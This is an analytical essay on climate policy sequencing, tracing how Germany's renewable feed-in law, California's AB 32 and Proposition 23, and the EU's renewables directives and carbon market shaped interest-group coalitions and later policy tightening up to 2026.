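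- The rate for new plants fell each year, by about 1.5% for wind and 5% for solar, to make manufacturers cut their costs. A solar roof installed in 2003 received 45.7 cents for its whole 20 years.

According to Jacobsson and Lauber, the Greens lobbied other MPs with help from organisations including environmental groups, both solar industry associations, three solar cell makers, the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and VDMA, whose roughly 3,000 member firms employed about a million people. The utilities split when a large one, PreussenElektra, testified in favour of part of the bill because the Act would spread the cost evenly across the country. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), which represents both manufacturers that buy electricity and those that sell equipment, strongly opposed the Act.

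The Greens gained seats in 2002 and got responsibility for renewable energy transferred from the economics ministry to the environment ministry, which a Green minister ran. The following year Wolfgang Clement, the new economics minister and a politician from the coal state of North Rhine-Westphalia, questioned the principle of feed-in tariffs. The dispute led an association of small and medium-sized businesses and the service workers' union ver.di to join the Act's defenders. Each attack so far had enlarged the coalition, though by this time it also relied on a friendly government and the environment ministry.

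### Higher targets and the cost crisis

In the early 2000s Germany aimed to get 20% of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. It later raised this target to 30%, then adopted a goal of at least 80% by 2050, and now aims for 80% by 2030. Clean Energy Wire's *Small rooftop solar to keep guaranteed feed-in payments under tentative coalition deal* (2026) reports that renewables covered about 61% of demand in the first nine months of 2026.

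Pahle and colleagues treat the rising targets as the clearest sign of stricter policy in Germany and attribute them mostly to cheaper technology. Solar power needed support of around €500 per megawatt-hour in 2000. By 2017, they write, large solar plants cost "around 7 €/MWh". This is almost certainly an error for 70, since even in 2026 the maximum support for new solar plants was €59. They think Germany would probably not have adopted its long-term plan for a renewable electricity system in 2011 without this fall in cost. The Fukushima nuclear accident earlier that year is another likely cause. The targets are also weak evidence of stricter policy, because the government pursued them mainly by paying for more wind and solar plants rather than by limiting emissions.

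The payments became a political problem when households and businesses installed solar panels faster than the government had expected. The Act put no annual limit on new plants, so every roof that met the conditions received the tariff. Electricity customers paid for it through a surcharge, which worked roughly like this:

surcharge = (payments to renewable plants − market value of their electricity) ÷ electricity use that pays the surcharge

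Suppose the payments come to €20 billion, the electricity sells for €4 billion, and customers use 400 million megawatt-hours. The surcharge is then €40 per megawatt-hour. If companies that use a quarter of the electricity are exempt, the surcharge rises to €53 for everyone else. If the market price then drops and the same renewable electricity sells for €3 billion, the surcharge rises to €57. Wind and solar plants tend to lower the market price when they produce a lot, so a higher surcharge offset part of what customers saved. Falling panel prices did not reduce the payments the government had already promised to owners of older panels.

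The real surcharge rose from €35.9 per megawatt-hour in 2012 to €52.7 in 2013. For a household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year, the annual charge rose from about €126 to €184 before tax. Pahle and colleagues describe substantial public criticism and call the episode a "cost crisis".

Energy-intensive companies had been asking for relief since the Act's early years. Only 40 firms had qualified for the first hardship clause by the end of 2003, but by 2016 more than 2,100 companies, using about a quarter of Germany's electricity, were exempt from at least part of the surcharge. The exemptions probably kept these companies from fighting the Act much harder, but they raised the bills of the households and small firms that still paid the full surcharge.

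*Compulsive Policy Making* (Hoppmann et al., 2014) finds that governments changed the solar tariff many times, often to fix a specific problem. A larger change came in 2014, when a sliding premium began to replace the fixed tariff. Under the premium, a plant's owner sells electricity on the market and receives a top-up when the market price is below a reference value. If the reference value is 7 cents and the market pays 4, the top-up is 3 cents. From 2017, companies that wanted to build large plants had to bid for the reference value in auctions, and the lowest bids won.

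Auctions cut the cost of each new plant, which made the policy cheaper, but they also narrowed the group of people who could gain a new stake in the policy. Bidders have to spend money on planning with no assurance of winning, and a company with 20 projects can absorb a few losing bids more easily than a village cooperative with one. Small rooftop systems kept their fixed tariff and became the centre of the next dispute.

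### The carbon price and the coal exit

Germany's national carbon price took effect in January 2021 at €25 a tonne. It applied to fuels for heating and road transport, since power stations and heavy industry were already in the EU carbon market. The federal government had first settled on €10. The Greens were in opposition nationally, but they belonged to enough state governments to hold up other parts of the climate package in the Bundesrat, which represents the states. They used this position to obtain the higher price.

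The renewable energy industry's umbrella organisation, the German Renewable Energy Federation (BEE), called for a carbon price in 2019 and criticised €10 as too low. It wanted the price in addition to the EEG, not as a replacement. This contrasts with the anecdotal reports of renewable companies resisting a carbon price, but one would expect it of firms that think their subsidies are safe.

There is little sign that BEE's support was decisive. Germany had seen large school strikes for the climate that year, the Greens had just won a fifth of the vote in the European election, and the country expected to miss its binding EU targets for emissions from transport and buildings. The carbon price also did little to raise costs for the direct rivals of wind and solar companies, because it did not add to the charge on coal-fired electricity. Wind and solar companies could expect to gain later, as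 more expensive petrol and heating oil persuaded people to buy electric cars and heat pumps.

The surcharge provides a firmer connection between the subsidy and the carbon price. It made electricity expensive compared with gas and oil, which discouraged the switch to electric heating and transport that the government wanted. The government used part of the carbon revenue to lower the surcharge, so it could offer voters some relief in return for higher fuel prices. The cost of the subsidy thus became an argument for the carbon price, a mechanism that the 2015 version of the sequencing argument did not describe.

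In 2020, Germany's parliament voted to close the last coal power stations by 2038. Industry, trade unions, environmental groups and the coal regions had negotiated the plan in a commission. The government agreed to pay €4.35 billion to the companies that ran the lignite mines and power stations, and far more in aid to the mining regions. The renewable energy lobby would not have needed to concede so much if it had been strong enough to outvote coal. Cheaper technology is a better explanation for the decision. Wind and solar already supplied a large share of Germany's electricity by then, and new plants were affordable, so politicians could set a closing date without explaining where the power would come from.

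### The 2026 fight over rooftop solar and biogas

In July 2022, with electricity prices soaring after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government cut the surcharge to zero. The federal budget has paid for the EEG since then. Households no longer see the cost on their electricity bills, but the payments now compete with other government spending. In 2003, conservative politicians had attacked the EEG as a burden on the budget. Jacobsson and Lauber point out that electricity customers were paying for it at the time, but the same criticism would be accurate now.

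Germany had to revise the Act by the end of 2026, when the European Commission's approval of the existing payments expired. New EU rules also require subsidised plants to return windfall profits from 2027. Katherina Reiche, the conservative economics minister, used the revision to seek savings. She argued that small rooftop systems were now profitable without a guaranteed price. In July the cabinet approved a bill that would have reduced the tariff for new small systems in 2027 and ended it three years later.

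The solar industry association BSW fought to keep the payments. It cited a finding by the research institute EWI that a typical new system on a family home needed support of only 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and it warned that the ministry's plan put tens of thousands of jobs at risk. As in 2000, BDI took the other side and told the government to keep to its cuts. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar lobby, industry and NGOs make last push to shape Germany's renewables reform* (2026) also reports a split among the Act's old supporters. Farmers and environmentalists had demonstrated together for the feed-in law in 1997, but the environmental umbrella group DNR now opposed a plan to expand payments for biogas, much of which comes from maize, because energy crops for biogas already took up about 1.5 million hectares of farmland.

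MPs from the two governing parties agreed to restore much of what Reiche had tried to remove. Their compromise at the end of November kept the rooftop tariff and expanded biogas. Government sources said it would have raised total support €20 billion above the ministry's first draft. Biogas accounted for €14 billion of the difference. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026) attributes the biogas expansion mostly to pressure from the CSU, the Bavarian sister party of Reiche's Christian Democrats. The parties withdrew the deal after the chancellor's office intervened.

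They reached another agreement on 8 December. New rooftop systems of up to 20 kilowatts will receive 7 cents per kilowatt-hour if they start operating in 2027 or 2028, 6.5 cents in 2029 and 6 cents in 2030, according to a news agency report on BÖRSE ONLINE. From 2031, payments for new systems will follow the market value of the electricity. The government will auction support for 7 gigawatts of biomass plants by 2032, slightly less than in the November compromise but far more than Reiche had planned. BSW welcomed the agreement. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, in *Abschließende Einigung zu Netzpaket und EEG* (2026), called the biogas support excessive and objected that the rooftop tariff would end a year earlier than the previous deal promised.

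The episode supports part of the economists' warning. In 2026, twenty-six years after the EEG passed, the groups it pays still had enough influence to make the government retreat and to protect their payments. The lock-in was only partial, because the rooftop tariff now declines on a schedule and has an end date. The new rates are also a small fraction of the 50.6 cents Germany paid in 2000. When the parties announced the agreement, the Bundestag was due to vote two days later, and the reform still had to pass the Bundesrat.

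## California's climate law and the defeat of Proposition 23

The coalition that grew up around Germany's feed-in law mostly defended its own payments, whereas California's equivalent defended a limit on emissions. Proposition 23, on the November 2010 ballot, would have suspended the state's economy-wide climate law. Voters rejected it by 23 percentage points, even though unemployment in the state was above 12% and Republicans won control of the US House of Representatives the same day.

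### The 2006 law and the plan to suspend it

The Global Warming Solutions Act of 2006, usually called AB 32, required California to return its greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. The legislature left the method to the state's Air Resources Board. The board's 2008 plan included an emissions trading system, a standard for lower-carbon transport fuel and a requirement that utilities get 33% of their electricity from renewable sources.

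According to *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* (Biber 2013), California passed the country's first efficiency standards for appliances in 1974 and gave renewable electricity tax credits and other subsidies in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The state then lost interest for about a decade, until the late 1990s. In 2002 it adopted a 20% renewable quota and a law limiting carbon emissions from cars. This is roughly the order that advocates of sequencing recommend, although the efficiency standards, a form of regulation, came before the subsidies.

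Proposition 23, a ballot initiative proposed by citizen petition, would have suspended AB 32 until unemployment had stayed at or below 5.5% for four consecutive quarters. The Legislative Analyst's Office's official assessment for voters, *Proposition 23* (2010), found that this had happened only three times since 1970. Forecasters expected unemployment to stay above 8% for another five years, so the suspension would probably have been long. E2, an environmental business group that helped run the opposing campaign, claims in *Defeating California's Dirty Energy Initiative* (2010) that the sponsors picked 5.5% because it looked reasonable and would be hard to reach. But the figure was not arbitrary, since unemployment had been 4.8% when the governor signed AB 32.

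Suspending the law would have stopped the trading system, the fuel standard and the 33% renewable requirement. The car standards, the rooftop solar programme, the building codes and the existing 20% quota would have continued because they rested on other laws. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that these other laws accounted for more than half of the planned emissions cuts. It also expected the state's economy to be modestly larger if the measure passed.

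The trading system did not start until 2013, so companies did not yet have to buy permits when Californians voted. Most of AB 32's costs were still ahead, and the result can't show how people would have voted on a carbon price they were already paying.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Supporters of Proposition 23 raised about $10.5 million and opponents about $31 million. The table lists the five largest donors on each side. Most of the amounts are from Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 23, Suspension of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Reduction Law Initiative (2010)*. The amounts for Valero and Tesoro are from Biber, whose totals include their last donations.

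| For Proposition 23 | Amount | Against Proposition 23 | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valero, Texas refiner | over $5 million | Tom Steyer, investor | $5.0 million |
| Tesoro, Texas refiner | about $2 million | National Wildlife Federation | $3.0 million |
| Flint Hills Resources, part of Koch Industries | $1.0 million | John and Ann Doerr, technology investor and his wife | $2.1 million |
| Marathon Petroleum | $0.5 million | Natural Resources Defense Council | $1.9 million |
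| Adam Smith Foundation | $0.5 million | Sierra Club | $1.7 million |

Valero and Tesoro had more to lose than most oil companies. Both ran refineries in California, but unlike Chevron or ExxonMobil they had no oil fields, so they depended on the thin profits from refining. They had also invested in equipment for heavy, high-sulphur crude oil, and the new fuel standard would have penalised the large amount of energy needed to refine it. According to E2, Tesoro told other refiners in April 2010 that they could back the initiative instead of spending money on compliance.

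Steyer, a San Francisco hedge fund manager who also invested in clean technology, co-chaired the campaign against Proposition 23 with George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state. Biber traces at least 30% of the opponents' money to people and companies with a clear stake in clean technology. Many donors did not state their business, so Biber thinks the true share was higher. Much of the rest came from environmental groups and rich individuals such as Bill Gates.

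### New firms and converted firms

AB 32's defenders had more money than its opponents, although one would expect the opposite for a climate law. Biber attributes this to California's earlier energy policies. He argues that they created firms that wanted the law to survive and also changed what existing firms wanted, so that few of them joined the campaign against it. The evidence for these two effects differs.

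California had a large clean technology industry. Its companies received 40% to 50% of American venture capital in the field from 2006 to 2010. Estimates of the workforce ranged from about 30,000 to 174,000, depending on which jobs the researchers counted. Some firms had a direct interest in the vote. According to an article on Common Dreams, the chief executive of the solar manufacturer SunPower told reporters that the company would now open a factory near San Francisco, and would have considered another state if Proposition 23 had passed.

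It is harder to show that state policy built this industry. Silicon Valley already had the investors and engineers, and Biber concedes that causation is difficult to prove. He cites surveys in which most clean technology investors called California's policies important to their decisions. But the Natural Resources Defense Council and E2 published those surveys, and both groups later campaigned against Proposition 23.

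The new firms were also less active than the theory predicts. Most of their donations arrived in the last weeks of the campaign, and Biber finds their absence before then "somewhat mysterious". One explanation he suggests is that the measure left the renewable quota alone. This is only partly right. A wind company's existing sales were safe, but the measure put the higher 33% requirement at risk. Counties that produced more renewable energy were no more likely to vote against the measure. Even without the clean technology donors that Biber could identify, the opponents would have had about twice as much money as the supporters.

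The utilities are better evidence for his account. Under traditional American regulation, a utility earns more when it sells more electricity, so it has little reason to welcome efficiency. California changed its rules in the 1970s so that utilities could profit from helping customers use less, and the 2002 quota pushed them to invest in renewable power. The three largest utilities all opposed Proposition 23. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gave $500,000 to the campaign against it and had supported AB 32 in 2006. PG&E also had plenty of hydropower and natural gas, so limits on carbon would cost it less than they would cost a utility that burned coal. Because the hydropower depended on California's rivers, that advantage was not entirely a result of the state's laws.

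Other large companies stayed out of the campaign. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had led the opposition to AB 32 in 2006, took no position in 2010. Chevron and the oil industry's regional association had also opposed AB 32, but neither gave money to the Yes campaign. Biber suggests that by then companies had invested in complying with the law and no longer gained from repealing it. He cites a letter in which Chevron described its spending on efficiency and asked regulators not to penalise companies that had acted early.

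If he is right, these companies' shift is evidence that a regulation can weaken its own opponents once it has passed, but it doesn't show that subsidies made the regulation possible. The companies still opposed climate regulation in 2006, after three decades of subsidies and efficiency standards. They shifted over the next four years, when AB 32 was in force. PG&E, which supported the law from the beginning, fits the sequencing argument much better.

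### A Democratic state, a Texan villain and a good campaign

California leans heavily Democratic, and the best predictor of a county's vote on Proposition 23 was its vote for governor. But the measure did worse than any Republican candidate for statewide office. It lost in San Diego County, where registered Republicans slightly outnumbered Democrats, and in Placer County, where 48% of registered voters were Republicans and 29% were Democrats. More people voted against it than voted for Jerry Brown, the Democrat who won the governorship. Californians also don't reliably vote for the environment. They rejected a vehicle fee to pay for state parks by 57% to 43% on the same day, and one study of 16 environmental initiatives between 1970 and 1994 found that environmental groups got the result they wanted in only half of them.

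Biber compares the vote on Proposition 23 with the 2009 vote in Congress on the federal climate bill. Representatives from districts with high carbon emissions were less likely to vote for the bill, but a California county's emissions per person had no relationship with its vote on Proposition 23. He thinks voters saw few local companies complaining about AB 32 and concluded that it did not threaten their jobs. But he warns that county totals can't show how individuals decided, and that members of Congress answer to lobbyists as well as voters.

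Party leaders may have given voters a similar signal. AB 32's most prominent defender was the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, and Meg Whitman, the Republican candidate to succeed him, also opposed Proposition 23. Republican voters who wanted to keep the law could therefore do so without siding with the Democrats.

Opponents made the Yes campaign's funders their main target. More than 70% of that campaign's money came from outside California, and opponents used the phrase "two Texas oil companies" in every message. About 30% of the opponents' own money also came from other states. They mostly avoided talking about climate change because their polling had found that it moved only people who already agreed with them. In a survey of 1,200 likely voters that April, the strongest argument against the measure was air pollution. The same survey suggested that the measure could pass if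 people came to see it as a jobs initiative.

Proposition 23 trailed by 48% to 36% in a public poll in early July, then led by 40% to 38% in another in September. Both sides began television advertising on 27 September, and by late October a poll showed the measure behind again, by 48% to 37%. Most undecided voters then voted against it, as they often do with initiatives. The July poll suggests that the measure was in trouble before the television advertising began, although the advertising and the opponents' 2.8 million phone calls probably widened the margin.

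Biber argues that earlier policies made it possible to cast the measure's backers as Texan villains, since the label would not have stuck if Californian companies had been paying for the measure too. But there are other possible reasons why those companies stayed out. E2 credits Schwarzenegger, who spent much of the autumn persuading businesses not to get involved, and says the attacks on Valero and Tesoro made the measure look like a bad bet. E2 had an obvious interest in praising the campaign, but Biber himself allows that oil companies may have expected to lose, or feared that angry politicians would retaliate with a tax on oil production. Any of these reasons would have kept companies neutral even if the earlier policies had not changed what they wanted.

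### Proposition 26

Proposition 26, on the same ballot, helps to separate these explanations. It reclassified many regulatory fees on business as taxes, so the legislature could pass them only with a two-thirds vote. Its targets included a possible charge on oil production and the auctions of emission permits planned under AB 32. It passed by 52.5% to 47.5%.

The companies that had been neutral on Proposition 23 took a side on Proposition 26. The Chamber of Commerce was the largest contributor. Chevron gave $3.9 million to a fund that supported Proposition 26 and fought another measure on the state budget, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oil and tobacco companies face off against environmentalists on Prop. 26* (2010). Alcohol and tobacco companies, which wanted to stop local fees on their products, added millions more. Steyer gave the opposition $1 million and Doerr gave $400,000, but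 not until late October. Opponents raised $6.6 million in all, and supporters outspent them three to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawyers, lobbyists, politicians scramble to determine impact of Prop. 26* (2010).

Chevron and the Chamber had not come to accept the cost of climate policy. They declined to join an unpopular campaign against a well-known law, but they paid for a technical measure on the same ballot that would make such laws harder to fund. After the election, the Chamber's chief executive said that auctioning permits was a tax and would probably need a two-thirds vote.

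In both contests the side with roughly three times as much money won, as one would expect if campaigns decided the results. The comparison is imperfect, because Proposition 26 did not mention the climate, its advertisements attacked "hidden taxes" on food and drink, and few voters had heard of it. But the coalition's limits are clear enough. It could defend AB 32 by name against opponents from outside the state but could not mobilise in time against an obscure rule that California businesses supported.

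### Tighter targets and what they cost

The defeat of Proposition 23 only preserved an existing law, but California's climate policy later became stricter. In 2016 the legislature required emissions to fall to 40% below the 1990 level by 2030. The Chamber and the oil industry opposed the new target, but the bill needed only a simple majority to pass.

Extending the carbon market was more difficult. The Chamber had sued in 2012 to stop the permit auctions, arguing that they were an illegal tax. It lost on appeal in April 2017, but the board's authority to run the market was due to expire in 2020, and Brown wanted a two-thirds vote to protect an extension from the same challenge, which gave industry a strong bargaining position. The Chamber, the oil industry and several large environmental groups supported the 2017 law that extended the market to 2030, and eight Republicans voted for it. Environmental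 justice groups, which represent poor communities near refineries and other polluters, opposed it.

Companies got a ceiling on the permit price, and industries that might otherwise leave the state kept their free permits. The trading system became the state's only means of making refineries cut greenhouse gases, and local air agencies lost the power to limit refineries' carbon dioxide. In return, the law lowered the share of emissions that a company could cover with offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions outside the system, for example by protecting forests. The limit, previously 8%, became 4% until 2025 and 6% afterwards, and at least half the offsets had to come from projects that directly benefited California's environment.

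In September 2025 California extended the market again, to 2045, and renamed it "cap and invest". The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the bill, shows that the bill tied the cap to a much stricter goal, an 85% cut in emissions by 2045. The board must also now remove one permit from the next year's supply for each offset that companies use. Previously, each offset let a company emit a tonne more than the cap allowed.

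The Environmental Defense Fund, the Union of Concerned Scientists and NextGen California, a group that Steyer founded, argued for the bill. Environmental justice groups again opposed it. The oil industry's association first opposed the bill, then became neutral after refiners threatened to close plants and Governor Gavin Newsom decided he needed to keep them open. The bill kept the price ceiling and extended the refineries' protections to 2046. CalMatters (2025) reports that the wider package allowed new drilling in Kern County and that state regulators suspended a planned cap on refiners' profits for five years.

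After nineteen years of climate law, oil companies could still win these concessions because Californians still bought petrol. Clean energy companies were not strong enough to make the concessions unnecessary. Money from permit sales had meanwhile created new beneficiaries, including the state's high-speed railway, which will now receive $1 billion a year.

The Chamber opposed the 2025 bill because it moved free permits from gas utilities to electric ones, which the Chamber said would raise costs for households and small businesses that use gas. It had fought AB 32 in 2006, stayed neutral in 2010, sued over the auctions in 2012 and supported the extension in 2017. The Chamber seems to have judged each measure on its terms rather than become a lasting supporter of climate regulation.

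## The European Union's renewables policy and its carbon market

The European Union adopted its first renewables directive in 2001 and passed the law creating its carbon market two years later, so it too supported clean technology before it priced carbon. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, traced both policies up to 2018 and concluded that renewables policy had helped the carbon market, mainly because subsidies made renewable electricity cheaper. According to the sequencing argument, the renewable energy industry should demand a carbon price, but the industry did not support the carbon market at first and competed with the market's advocates for years.

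The study combines process tracing with interviews of 19 experts, most of them government or EU officials. Leipprand and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward Germans, who made up 11 of the 19, and attribute it to personal contacts. Only one interviewee came from central or eastern Europe, where many governments resisted a tighter carbon market. None came from a power company or a renewable energy association, so the interviews give only second-hand evidence of what those companies wanted. The researchers chose the EU because it had repeatedly raised its climate targets. Their study can therefore explain how policy became stricter there, but not how often subsidies lead to that result.

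### Three renewables directives

The directives set targets and left the subsidies to national governments. The first aimed for renewables to supply 22% of the EU's electricity by 2010, but its national targets were not binding. The second, in 2009, also covered heating and transport. It set a goal of 20% of all energy by 2020 and gave every country a binding target, with easier ones for poorer countries. The third, in 2018, raised the goal to 32% by 2030 but dropped the binding national targets. If countries' plans do not add up to the EU goal, the European Commission can calculate what each should contribute and press those falling short to do more. Three interviewees considered the loss of binding targets a serious risk, while three thought closer monitoring might make up for it. The policy did not clearly become stricter, because the targets rose but the obligations weakened.

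Renewable energy lobbies had grown up in the countries with ambitious subsidies and were strong enough in Brussels to influence the 2009 directive, which fits the sequencing argument. But the binding targets also depended on good timing. Germany proposed them in 2007, and the British government under Tony Blair unexpectedly agreed, but soon went back to wanting only an emissions target.

National subsidies also made governments resist stronger EU rules. Spain and several other countries had lost control of the cost of their subsidies, and seven interviewees said such experiences reduced support for a stricter European policy. The Commission twice proposed an EU-wide market in renewable energy certificates, which it expected to reduce costs, but countries with successful programmes resisted it to protect their own rules and industries. *Sequencing in Multi-Level Governance* (Flachsland, Leipprand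 and Pahle), an earlier summary of the same research, contrasts this with the carbon market, where governments had no existing national rules to defend. The early subsidies had created supporters of renewable energy, but some of those supporters opposed a common European policy.

### A falling cap and too many permits

The carbon market opened in 2005 with a pilot phase for power stations and heavy industry. Each government decided how many permits its companies would receive and gave nearly all of them away. Extra permits helped a country's own factories, while the other countries shared the harm to the market. Governments therefore issued too many permits, and the price stayed low.

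The 2009 reform replaced the national caps with a single EU cap from 2013. Power companies had to start buying their permits at auction. Other industries kept many free permits, which the EU now allocated by common rules.

The single cap fell by 1.74% a year, and the 2018 reform raised the rate to 2.2% from 2021. Both rates are percentages of a fixed starting amount, not of the previous year's cap, so at a given rate the cap loses the same number of permits every year and eventually reaches zero. If the starting amount were 2 billion permits, the cap would fall by about 35 million a year at the 1.74% rate and reach zero after about 57 years, compared with 44 million a year and about 45 years at the 2.2% rate.

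Even a falling cap has little effect while companies hold more permits than they need. The economic crisis that began in 2008 reduced industrial output, and companies could also meet their obligations with cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2014 the surplus had reached about 2 billion permits. The EU postponed the sale of 900 million, then agreed in 2015 to set up a market stability reserve. When more than 833 million unused permits are in circulation, governments auction fewer and put the difference in the reserve, which releases some if the number falls below 400 million.

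Under the original rules, the reserve would have taken in 12% of the permits in circulation each year. The 2018 reform doubled this to 24% for the reserve's first five years, starting in 2019. With 1,500 million permits in circulation, governments would withhold 360 million in a year instead of 180 million. The reform also cancelled permits once the reserve exceeded a certain size, so a surplus could permanently cut emissions. From the summer of 2018 until the end of 2019, the carbon price was around €20 to €30 a tonne.

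### Why the renewables industry distrusted the carbon market

The Commission had promoted emissions trading as a cheaper way to meet climate targets than separate national policies, which was awkward for companies that depended on those policies. Two interviewees said that renewable energy associations, environmental groups and Green parties did not support the carbon market at first. These groups doubted it would reduce emissions much and saw it as a threat to renewable subsidies. For many years the carbon price was also too low to make wind and solar competitive, so the industry had little to gain from defending the market.

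Advocates of the carbon market objected to renewable subsidies because, under a fixed cap, the permits that a subsidised wind farm frees up let a coal plant elsewhere emit more. Economists call this the waterbed effect. Leipprand and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of its size, but lobbyists used it heavily as an argument against the subsidies. Around 2014, the UK and some other countries, supported by industry lobby groups, tried to get the EU's renewables target dropped in exchange for a strong emissions target. Seven interviewees described a strong rivalry between the two policy communities, and one summed up the common view as "more ETS is bad for renewables or the other way round".

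The rivalry eased as both policies changed. Once the EU began to withhold and cancel surplus permits, a new wind farm freed up fewer of them for coal plants. Governments reformed their subsidies, partly because the Commission's 2014 rules on state aid required them to use auctions. Renewable companies realised that a higher carbon price raises the market price of electricity, which makes their subsidies cheaper to fund. By the end of the decade, renewable companies were campaigning for stricter carbon pricing. Environmental groups and businesses had also helped to find compromises on the 2018 reform.

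Three interviewees noticed that some power companies had also begun to push for ambitious reform. Renewable subsidies had given these companies a new line of business, while the carbon price had made their coal plants less attractive. The study attributes the change to both policies and cannot separate their effects. The change resembles that of California's utilities, but three outsiders' impressions are weaker evidence than PG&E's $500,000 donation.

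Leipprand and colleagues conclude that renewables policy helped the carbon market mainly by reducing costs. They also give weight to learning, as officials noticed where the two policies conflicted and adjusted them. A coalition supporting both policies formed late and mattered less. The EU's record up to 2018 therefore supports one of the sequencing argument's two main mechanisms, cheaper technology, much better than the other, new interest groups.

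### How the carbon market tightened from within

The carbon market's low early prices also contributed to its later reform. Industry had warned before the market opened that it would be expensive, and the low prices were evidence against this. They also showed that the system was achieving little, which gave reformers a reason to tighten it. Four interviewees thought the low prices had made later reforms easier. This is also a kind of sequencing, but it starts with a weak carbon price instead of a subsidy.

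Because the carbon market gave industry free permits, companies that might have campaigned against the whole system concentrated on getting more of them. One interviewee recalled that "all they would ask for in meetings was higher shares of free allocation".

The EU made similar concessions to poorer member states in central and eastern Europe, many of which relied on coal and wanted to keep electricity cheap. The 2009 reform compensated them in several ways. When they later had enough votes to block the market stability reserve, the richer countries broke up the blocking group by agreeing that the poorer ones would contribute fewer permits to the reserve.

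Finally, the EU took control of the cap from national governments. Governments rarely give up such powers willingly, but seven interviewees said they were glad to in this case because bargaining with their own industries over permits had been slow and frustrating. After that, companies had less to gain by lobbying national governments, and a change of government in one country threatened the system less.

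These arrangements mostly kept opponents from organising against the carbon market. Its active supporters included a network of officials, researchers, campaigners and company specialists who had worked on it and wanted it to work. Finance ministries might also have supported it, since auctions raise revenue. Five interviewees thought the ministries had become more likely to do so, but six thought the effect was small because the sums were still modest.

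Other pressures also explain some of the tightening. The Commission championed the carbon market throughout, and Parliament often pushed to tighten it further. Two interviewees pointed out that the cap follows almost directly from the EU's international commitments, and a looser cap would have forced deeper cuts on sectors outside the market, such as road transport.

### The 2023 reform and the 2040 target

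The carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021, to more than €80 a tonne, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action* (2026). The EU still agreed its strictest reform yet in 2023. It roughly doubled the annual cut in the cap, to 4.3% from 2024 and 4.4% from 2028, which would bring the cap to zero by 2039. Manufacturers of goods such as steel and cement would lose their free permits between 2026 and 2034. In exchange, importers of these goods would pay a charge based on the emissions from making them.

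The reform also created a second trading system, for fuel used in road transport and buildings, which was due to start in 2027. It resembles the carbon price Germany introduced in 2021, and households will pay for it through more expensive petrol and heating. VATupdate's *Fit for 55* (2023), which reproduces Parliament's summary of the package, lists a Social Climate Fund to help people who would struggle with the cost.

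In February 2026, Parliament voted by 413 to 226 for a binding target to cut the EU's net emissions to 90% below their 1990 level by 2040, according to the European Parliament's *Framework for achieving climate neutrality* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Parliament narrowly adopts 2040 target based on EU Council position* reports that the text Parliament had agreed earlier allowed limited use of foreign carbon credits and postponed the second trading system to 2028. In June, Parliament and the member states agreed to protect households further by releasing 40 million extra permits, twice as many as planned, if a permit in the second system costs more than €45. The EU adopted a stricter long-term goal while delaying the policy that voters would notice most.

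### Who attacks the carbon market and who defends it

By early 2026 the main carbon market faced political opposition too. *Clash over ETS ahead of European Council* (Dell'Omodarme, 2026) reports that Italy asked to suspend the market temporarily. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in February that the EU should revise or postpone it, then softened his position. In March, ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the market an "existential risk" to important industries.

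The governments of Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain and Sweden defended the carbon market in *ETS the Cornerstone of EUs Climate Policy* (2026). They argued that Europe has little fossil fuel of its own, so cutting emissions makes its industry more competitive and its energy supply more secure. By May, however, Spain had joined Estonia, France and Germany in supporting the market but asking for easier rules for industry, according to Pacheco (2026).

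Past subsidies do not predict these positions well. Germany built one of the world's largest renewable energy industries but was not among the eight, and Italy led the opposition after spending so much on renewables that it had to cut its subsidies. Both countries have large manufacturing sectors that use a lot of energy, which may matter more than past subsidies.

The split among companies was closer to what the sequencing argument predicts. Some steel and chemical producers complained about the cost, and airlines opposed a plan to cover more international flights. The renewable energy industry, which had once seen the carbon market as a threat, now defended it. Beyond Fossil Fuels and other organisations (2026) cited statements of support from WindEurope, the wind industry's association, and from Nordic businesses. Klimatpolitiska rådet (2026), Sweden's climate policy council, noted that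 more than 150 companies and investors wanted a robust and predictable carbon market.

### The proposal to slow down

On 17 July, the Commission presented its plan for the years after 2030, which would cut the cap more slowly than the 2023 reform requires (see table).

| Years | Annual cut in the cap | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | Agreed in 2009 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | Agreed in 2018 |
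| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | Agreed in 2023 |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | Agreed in 2023 |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposed in 2026 |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposed in 2026 |

Installations in the market would come close to zero emissions around 2048 instead of 2039, according to Agence Europe. The environmental group WWF estimated that the plan would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions. The European Commission replies in *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) that keeping the 4.4% rate would go further than the 2040 target requires and would be unrealistic.

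Under the proposal, manufacturers that face foreign competition would keep some free permits until 2038. From 2031, companies would have to invest in cutting emissions within the EU to receive their full share. The market stability reserve would return to withdrawing surplus permits at the original 12% rate. WindEurope warned that the plan could slow the reduction of emissions and would fail to direct billions of euros to industrial electrification. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, disliked the conditions on free permits. Governments disagreed most over the same conditions, according to three diplomats cited in *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026).

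Two of the conditions that had helped the EU tighten the market were now missing. Permits were no longer cheap, so industry's complaints about cost were harder to dismiss, and the EU had begun to withdraw the free permits that had kept manufacturers from fighting the system. Leipprand and colleagues had noted that such compensation eased resistance to each reform without producing lasting support. The same is true of payments to poorer countries. Poland receives money from the market's Modernisation Fund, which pays for cleaner energy systems in lower-income member states, but it signed the March letter against the market. S&P Global reports that ten countries asked for a larger fund and a guaranteed share of any new money before the Commission published its plan.

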